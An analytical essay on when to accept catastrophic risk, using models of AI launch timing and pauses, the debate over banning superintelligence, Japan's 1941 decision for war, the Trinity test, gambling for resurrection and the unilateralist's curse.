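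Now suppose that extra income loses its value faster. If income is *c* times today's level, a year of life is worth 7 − 1/*c*. It is still worth 6 today, but no amount of income can raise it above 7. The planner now stops after about four and a half years, having taken a total risk of only about 4 percent.

Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI reduces death rates. For someone who values every year equally, doubling life expectancy would by itself justify a one-time risk of death of up to 50 percent. A rich person may have little use for more money but still want more years to enjoy it. The case for taking a large risk with AI therefore depends mainly on whether it would extend lives, and faster economic growth is not evidence that it would.

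### The case for a ban

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms. They think a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

Bostrom's reply is true over a long enough period, but his own model can support a long ban if the risk is as high as Yudkowsky and Soares think. At a starting risk of 99 percent, the best choice in the model is never to launch if there is no safety progress, to wait about 36 years if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, and to wait 16 years if it falls by 10 percent a year. With a 3 percent discount rate, the 36-year wait becomes 97 years. Someone who shared their pessimism could therefore support a ban lasting decades without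 giving any weight to future generations. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but Bostrom thinks they would eventually want to build superintelligence, with help from genetically engineered geniuses.

Bostrom's other objection is that a ban could backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or to secret military programs. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban, AI could advance dangerously fast afterward. A ban might also become permanent, or require a worldwide system of control that later became oppressive. He is more comfortable with a leading company pausing while it is ahead, because that kind of pause ends by itself when rivals catch up.

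A critic in the discussion answered that many of the items on Bostrom's list are examples of failed pauses, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms. That is correct, but a ban is also a remedy that might fail, so its supporters have to count the harm it would do in that case. But the list doesn't include probabilities, so it doesn't show that a ban would do more harm than good.

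### The dispute over pace in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace needed to be controlled, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

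OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks that summer, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). About 2.4 million people, or 0.03 percent of the world's population, die in two weeks. Even if the pause delayed superintelligence by two full weeks, and superintelligence would have prevented all of those deaths, the pause would still be better for existing people on average if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.03 percentage points. A year's delay would have to reduce the risk by about 0.8 points. Short pauses are therefore easy to justify if researchers use the time to make AI safer.

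In late September OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). This resembles Bostrom's policy of waiting for evidence rather than for a fixed date. His advice on timing is harder to apply, because he recommends moving quickly until developers have a system that could become a superintelligence, and then pausing. People who accept his whole argument can still disagree about whether to slow down now, because they may disagree about how close current systems are to that point.

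There may also be no single launch to delay. Bostrom accepts that superintelligence could arrive through many small advances, though he expects the same reasoning to apply. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh argues that each new system may add so little risk that the precautionary principle allows it, even though the principle would forbid the whole series. Fifty releases that each carried a 1 percent risk of extinction would together carry a risk of about 39 percent. A regulator who compared each release only with its own benefits might approve all 50.

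## Who judges that the gamble is needed, and how do they err?

A regulator who approves 50 AI releases because each carries only a 1 percent risk of extinction has to get that figure from someone, perhaps the company that wants to release the system. The survival test has the same weakness, because it is a rule for acting on estimates of the background risk, the added risk and the chance of success, and it provides no way to check whether those estimates are any good.

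### Japan's dangerous operation

In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, and the United States froze Japan's assets in response. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) says the resulting embargo cut off 80 percent of the oil Japan needed. According to Morton's *Japan's Decision for War*, a chapter of an American military history, the head of Japan's Planning Board, Teiichi Suzuki, expected the country to collapse within two years under the blockade. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told Emperor Hirohito that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war and that he doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time. He recommended dropping the alliance with Germany and Italy and reaching an agreement with the Americans.

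By September Nagano had changed his argument, telling the emperor that Japan was like a seriously ill patient who might slowly decline if left alone. An operation would be extremely dangerous but offered some hope of saving the patient's life, and the decision could not wait. If diplomacy failed, Japan would have to operate. This account comes from the memoir of Prince Fumimaro Konoye, then prime minister, which the U.S. Congress printed in its hearings on Pearl Harbor. Konoye had good reason to present himself as the man who tried to stop the war, so we should treat his version of private conversations with some caution.

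But Nagano's prepared statement for a conference the next day, *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*, makes much the same argument, that if war was coming, it had to come soon. Japan's oil and other supplies were shrinking every day, and American forces were growing so fast that Japan would find it difficult to oppose them by the second half of 1942.

Nagano had described Japan's predicament in detail, but he said much less about whether the operation would work and gave no estimate of its chance of success. He admitted that Japan had no means of conquering the United States or breaking its will to fight, and that a long war was what Japan wanted least. His plan was to seize territory rich in raw materials and hold it. After that, he thought, the outcome would depend mostly on the nation's total strength and on events elsewhere in the world.

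The emperor did question one estimate. General Hajime Sugiyama, the army's chief of staff, told him that operations in the South Pacific would take about three months. Konoye recalls the emperor replying that Sugiyama had promised in 1937 to finish the war in China in about a month, and it had now lasted four years. Sugiyama blamed the size of China's interior. The emperor answered that the Pacific was even bigger, and Sugiyama had no reply. Sugiyama's bad record was a reason to doubt his new estimate, since a forecaster's record is often the best available evidence about his next forecast.

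The conference adopted the plan anyway. Japan would decide on war if by early October it had no prospect of winning its demands through diplomacy, according to the text in the University of Virginia Law Library's *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*.

### The treatments Japan turned down

Nagano's patient could only have the operation or decline it, but Japan had other options, including a deal with the Americans. They wanted Japanese troops out of China, and on 12 October Konoye met his ministers to discuss whether to keep negotiating. The foreign minister said there was "room for an agreement", according to the Japanese archive JACAR. In Konoye's account, the foreign minister added that this depended on the army making some concession about the troops. The war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused to make one. Konoye suggested withdrawing the troops as a formality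 and then stationing some there again, but Tojo rejected that too. He feared the Americans would respond to any concession by demanding more.

Another option was to live with the embargo and make synthetic oil. Konoye says that Suzuki's board reported in the autumn that oil was the only serious shortage. For 2 billion yen, Japan could produce 530,000 tons of synthetic oil by the end of 1943 and 4 million by the end of 1944. Conquering the Dutch East Indies would bring in no more than 300,000 tons in the first year and 1.5 million in the second, because the defenders would destroy the wells and Japan would struggle to ship the oil home.

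These figures don't prove that synthetic oil would have been enough. Nobody had built the plants, and little of the oil would have arrived by the time Suzuki had earlier expected collapse. But conquest wouldn't have brought much oil quickly either, and the war would have used a lot of oil. Konoye says Suzuki agreed it was foolish to fight for such supplies, but told him the decision was really about domestic politics. Tojo, who succeeded Konoye as prime minister, still insisted in late November that the embargo would gradually ruin Japan. Konoye concluded that either Suzuki or Tojo must have been lying.

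The military planners considered a narrower set of choices. Morton describes four strategies they discussed in August. All four involved conquering Southeast Asia, and they differed mainly in the order of the attacks.

The comparison with a patient also hid the fact that the embargo was a response to Japan's own expansion. Japan could probably have ended it by giving up territory. That would have been humiliating, and Record argues that no self-respecting Japanese leader could have accepted it. This helps to explain the decision, but most of Japan's people could have lived without an empire, while a lost war could kill them in large numbers.

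### What historians dispute

Many historians have called Japan's decision to go to war with the United States irrational. The United States had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity, and Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, had predicted in 1940 that Tokyo would be burnt to the ground three times in a war. Record thinks the decision makes more sense given that Japan's leaders believed war was inevitable, their chances were getting worse, and Americans might tire of fighting from island to island. He blames the war on Japanese aggression and pride, but also on a mistaken American belief that an embargo would deter Japan rather than provoke it.

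In *The Evaluation of Decision to Wage War Against the United States*, Kobayashi (2025) explains Japan's decision to go to war through prospect theory, the psychological theory that people who think they are losing tend to take risks they would otherwise refuse. He focuses on the army's desires and emotions, and thinks the decision can't be explained if Japan was acting rationally. He and Record disagree about the word "rational", but both explain the decision by what the leaders could not bear to lose.

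Historians also disagree about who made the decision. *Who Moved Down to Pearl Harbor?* (Hatano, 2012) emphasizes army staff officers who gained influence as the crisis went on, while the historian Eri Hotta describes leaders who remained divided to the end and afterward. Hirohito's responsibility is still in dispute. The Christian Science Monitor's *New memo reveals Japanese leaders' thoughts on eve of Pearl Harbor* reports that an official's note from just before the attack described the emperor as calm and "unshakable" once he had decided. The article says the note supports the view that he bears some responsibility but is far from conclusive.

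According to Konoye, a naval official privately told the cabinet secretary before the October meeting that the navy wanted to avoid war but couldn't say so openly, and would leave the decision to the prime minister. An army official then asked for a public statement from the navy, because without one the army's leaders couldn't control their own men. The navy refused. Tojo sent word that he would have to reconsider if the navy minister told him plainly that the navy didn't want war. The minister never did, and Konoye's cabinet resigned on 16 October. If Konoye is right, Japan moved closer to war partly because neither service wanted to be the one to back down.

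### The Trinity test

The physicists who ran the first atomic bomb test, Trinity, in July 1945 had a much better way of estimating their added risk. Some of them had feared that the explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and ignite the whole atmosphere. They calculated how fast this fusion would release energy and how fast the hot gas would lose it. The losses were larger, so the reaction should die out. But the argument was complex, as Baum notes, and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

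People often say that the physicists also set a limit on the risk. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped work if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the calculations, rejected the story and said ignition was impossible. If he was right, the physicists never had a probability to compare with the limit.

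Such a limit would have been less strict than it sounds. With about 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. The limit would also have been hard to apply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the calculations had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, and that the atmosphere had a one in ten chance of igniting if they did. The total risk would then be 10 in a million, over the limit, even if the calculations gave a risk of zero. When a calculated risk is extremely small, most of the real risk may come from the possibility that the calculation is wrong.

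The physicists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Countries have since set off more than 2,000, one of them about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity.

Some of the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb overestimated the danger they were trying to remove. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realized in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb and told his colleagues, which helped to start the British bomb project. He later left the American project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

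Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the Trinity test. Japan was close to defeat, and the Americans now hoped that the bomb would make an invasion unnecessary. This new reason to continue may have been a good one, but a risk that seems acceptable to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first may not be acceptable to shorten a war that is nearly won. How much added risk is acceptable depends on the danger that remains, so people need to reassess it when the original danger disappears.

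### When someone else pays for failure

Accurate estimates don't help much if the person deciding won't bear the losses. One form of this problem is called *gambling for resurrection*, and the standard example is the American savings banks of the 1980s. Many had made long-term home loans at low fixed rates. When interest rates rose, they had to pay depositors more than they earned, and some eventually owed more than they owned. But the government insured the deposits, so people kept putting money into these banks, and the owners could use it for risky investments.

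Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and has only 95. Its owners can close it now or make an investment with a 20 percent chance of success.

| | Bank's assets | Owners receive | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close now | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| Investment succeeds (20%) | 150 | 50 | 0 |
| Investment fails (80%) | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Average if they invest | 78 | 10 | 32 |

The investment loses 17 on average, but the owners expect to gain 10 because the government pays for nearly all the failures. They would invest even if they knew all the probabilities exactly.

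In 1994 the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke applied the same idea to leaders at war. A leader who expects to lose office if she accepts defeat may keep fighting for a small chance of victory. If the war goes even worse, more people will die, but she will only lose the office she already expected to lose. If citizens threaten to remove leaders who lose wars, fewer leaders will start reckless ones, but a leader who is already losing will have more reason to fight on.

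Bold play can be right for a gambler who owes money to the mafia because she risks only her own life, while a leader in a similar position may be gambling with a whole country. A government that fears defeat in a war also has a selfish reason to accept more risk from advanced AI than would be best for humanity.

This explains part of what happened in Japan. The army would have lost a great deal of standing by leaving China, and ordinary people would suffer much of the harm from a failed war. But it doesn't explain everything, since Tojo proposed that the whole cabinet resign and start again if the navy wasn't willing to fight. Konoye recalls Tojo telling him that a man sometimes has to risk his life in a single leap. Konoye answered that someone might do that once or twice for himself, but not when he is responsible for 100 million people.

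The best protection is to intervene before the decision-maker has nothing left to lose. Regulators can close a weak bank while its owners still have their own money in it. Intervening early is harder with a leader at war, although a promise of a safe retirement may make it easier for her to accept a settlement.

### The unilateralist's curse

People can take too many gambles even if they are unselfish and have no bias towards action. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that each of 20 countries could cool the planet with reflective particles. Nineteen conclude that it would do more harm than good. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, which affects the whole world.

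If each of *N* actors has an independent chance *p* of wrongly thinking that a harmful action is worthwhile, the chance that at least one of them takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each actor independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging that the gamble is needed, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41 percent with five actors and 88 percent with 20. When any actor can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for everyone, and that actor is more likely to be badly wrong as the number of actors grows.

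Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. The winner may have paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*). Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a landowner who thought a few could do little harm, imported a dozen or two, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

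The 41 percent figure assumes that the actors make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same climate model, an error in it would mislead them all, and the chance that someone acted would be only 10 percent. But asking one another would then not help them catch the error.

### Remedies and what they cost

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways for well-meaning actors to avoid the unilateralist's curse. One is to share their evidence and reasoning, which may remove the disagreement. But sharing takes time, and sometimes the information itself is dangerous. In one of their examples, scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV have to decide whether to tell anyone.

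An actor can also correct her own estimate without talking to the others. She should ask what the action would be worth if she were the only one in favor of it, since that is when her decision matters. In one model, typical actions are as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and each actor's errors are about as large as the differences in value between actions. With two actors, each should go ahead only if the action seems worth at least 0.54 units, where one unit is the typical size of an error. With four actors, the threshold is 1 unit. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people who account for their own fallibility in this way mostly escape the unilateralist's curse. That may be true in theory, but overconfident people are unlikely to make a large enough correction.

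In the third approach, actors keep their own opinions but let the group decide. They might follow existing laws, hold a vote, or act only if they think a majority would agree. Even letting the tallest person decide would work in the model, because height has nothing to do with optimism.

Such rules can also stop people from doing something good. The table shows how often five actors would go ahead, depending on how likely each is to favor the action.

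| Chance that each actor favors it | Anyone may act | Majority must agree | All must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (harmful action) | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| 30% (good action that most people misjudge) | 83% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 90% (good action that most people recognize) | Almost 100% | 99% | 59% |

A majority vote stops nearly all harmful actions and blocks few good ones when most people can recognize them, but it blocks many good ones when only a few people see the benefit. If everyone has a veto, the unilateralist's curse works in reverse, because the most pessimistic actor decides. Five independent actors who each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good remedy will block it 41 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues mention the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution alone. Versions of the precautionary principle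 that would let any serious objection stop a remedy have the same problem.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes that history may favor people who acted alone, which Bostrom and colleagues concede. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful correction.

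This is a reasonable defense of whistleblowers and unpopular scientists, because a society can survive their failures. It is much weaker for actions that could kill everyone, as is Alexander's case for betting on new technology.

### Imposing a risk on other people

A vote among five countries that could cool the planet would leave out nearly 200 others that would have to live with the result. Bostrom and colleagues suggest it may be fairer to count everyone affected, or wiser to count everyone competent to judge. Counting only countries able to act could also bias the vote towards action, because countries that thought the technology was a bad idea may never have developed it. A country that plans to go ahead whatever the result also has a weak claim to take part in the vote.

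Even a fair vote doesn't show that the majority may endanger the minority. A dying patient can accept a dangerous drug for herself but not for her neighbors. Sven Ove Hansson, who used the dying lake to examine maximin, has proposed a rule for such cases in his work on the ethics of risk. He starts from everyone's right not to be put at risk by others. Taken literally, this right would forbid people to drive, so he allows people to expose someone to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Other drivers put her in some danger, but she can drive too, and trucks bring the food she buys.

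Hansson's rule can conflict with expected value. Suppose a remedy would cut the risk of disaster in one country from 20 percent to 5 percent, but raise it in another country of the same size from 5 percent to 10 percent. The average risk would fall from 12.5 percent to 7.5 percent, so using the remedy has the higher expected value. Hansson's rule would forbid it unless the second country got enough in return to be better off overall. Solar geoengineering might have effects like this, since cooling would probably save lives in hot places and cause deaths in cold ones.

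Doing nothing also imposes risks. If the second country blocks the remedy, the first is left with a 20 percent risk that it never agreed to. A rule against exposing anyone to a serious risk without their consent would forbid both choices, as does the strong precautionary principle that Sunstein criticizes.

This reply is most convincing when the people who object to the remedy are also causing the danger. A high-emitting country can't easily say it is only refusing to act, because it is adding to the warming that others suffer. The reply is less convincing when nobody caused the danger, as with a natural disease or an asteroid. Many people think harming someone is worse than failing to help her, so the second country could reasonably ask for extra protection. But it would be extreme to say that a small added risk to one country always matters more than a large existing risk to another.

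Hansson's rule works better if people apply it to the status quo as well as to the remedy. Low-lying and very hot countries could then argue that current emissions expose them to serious danger and mainly benefit others. If neither option passes, the rule at least shows who would be treated unfairly under each, and so who should be compensated.

Fair procedures can partly settle this by determining who has the final say, how much evidence the supporters of a remedy must provide, who compensates the people it harms, and who can stop it once it has started. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February they met at Asilomar in California and set guidelines for continuing. The pause held because the researchers who could have broken it had agreed to it. But the public, who would have shared the danger from an escaped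 microbe, had much less say.

No procedure can get consent from people who haven't been born, or produce a reliable probability when nobody has the evidence for one. It can only bring out doubts people are willing to express. Japan's leaders met many times in the autumn of 1941, sometimes in front of the emperor, but the navy still kept its strongest doubts private. If the ministers had written down their estimates of Japan's chances before hearing one another's, Tojo might have received the statement he said would make him reconsider.
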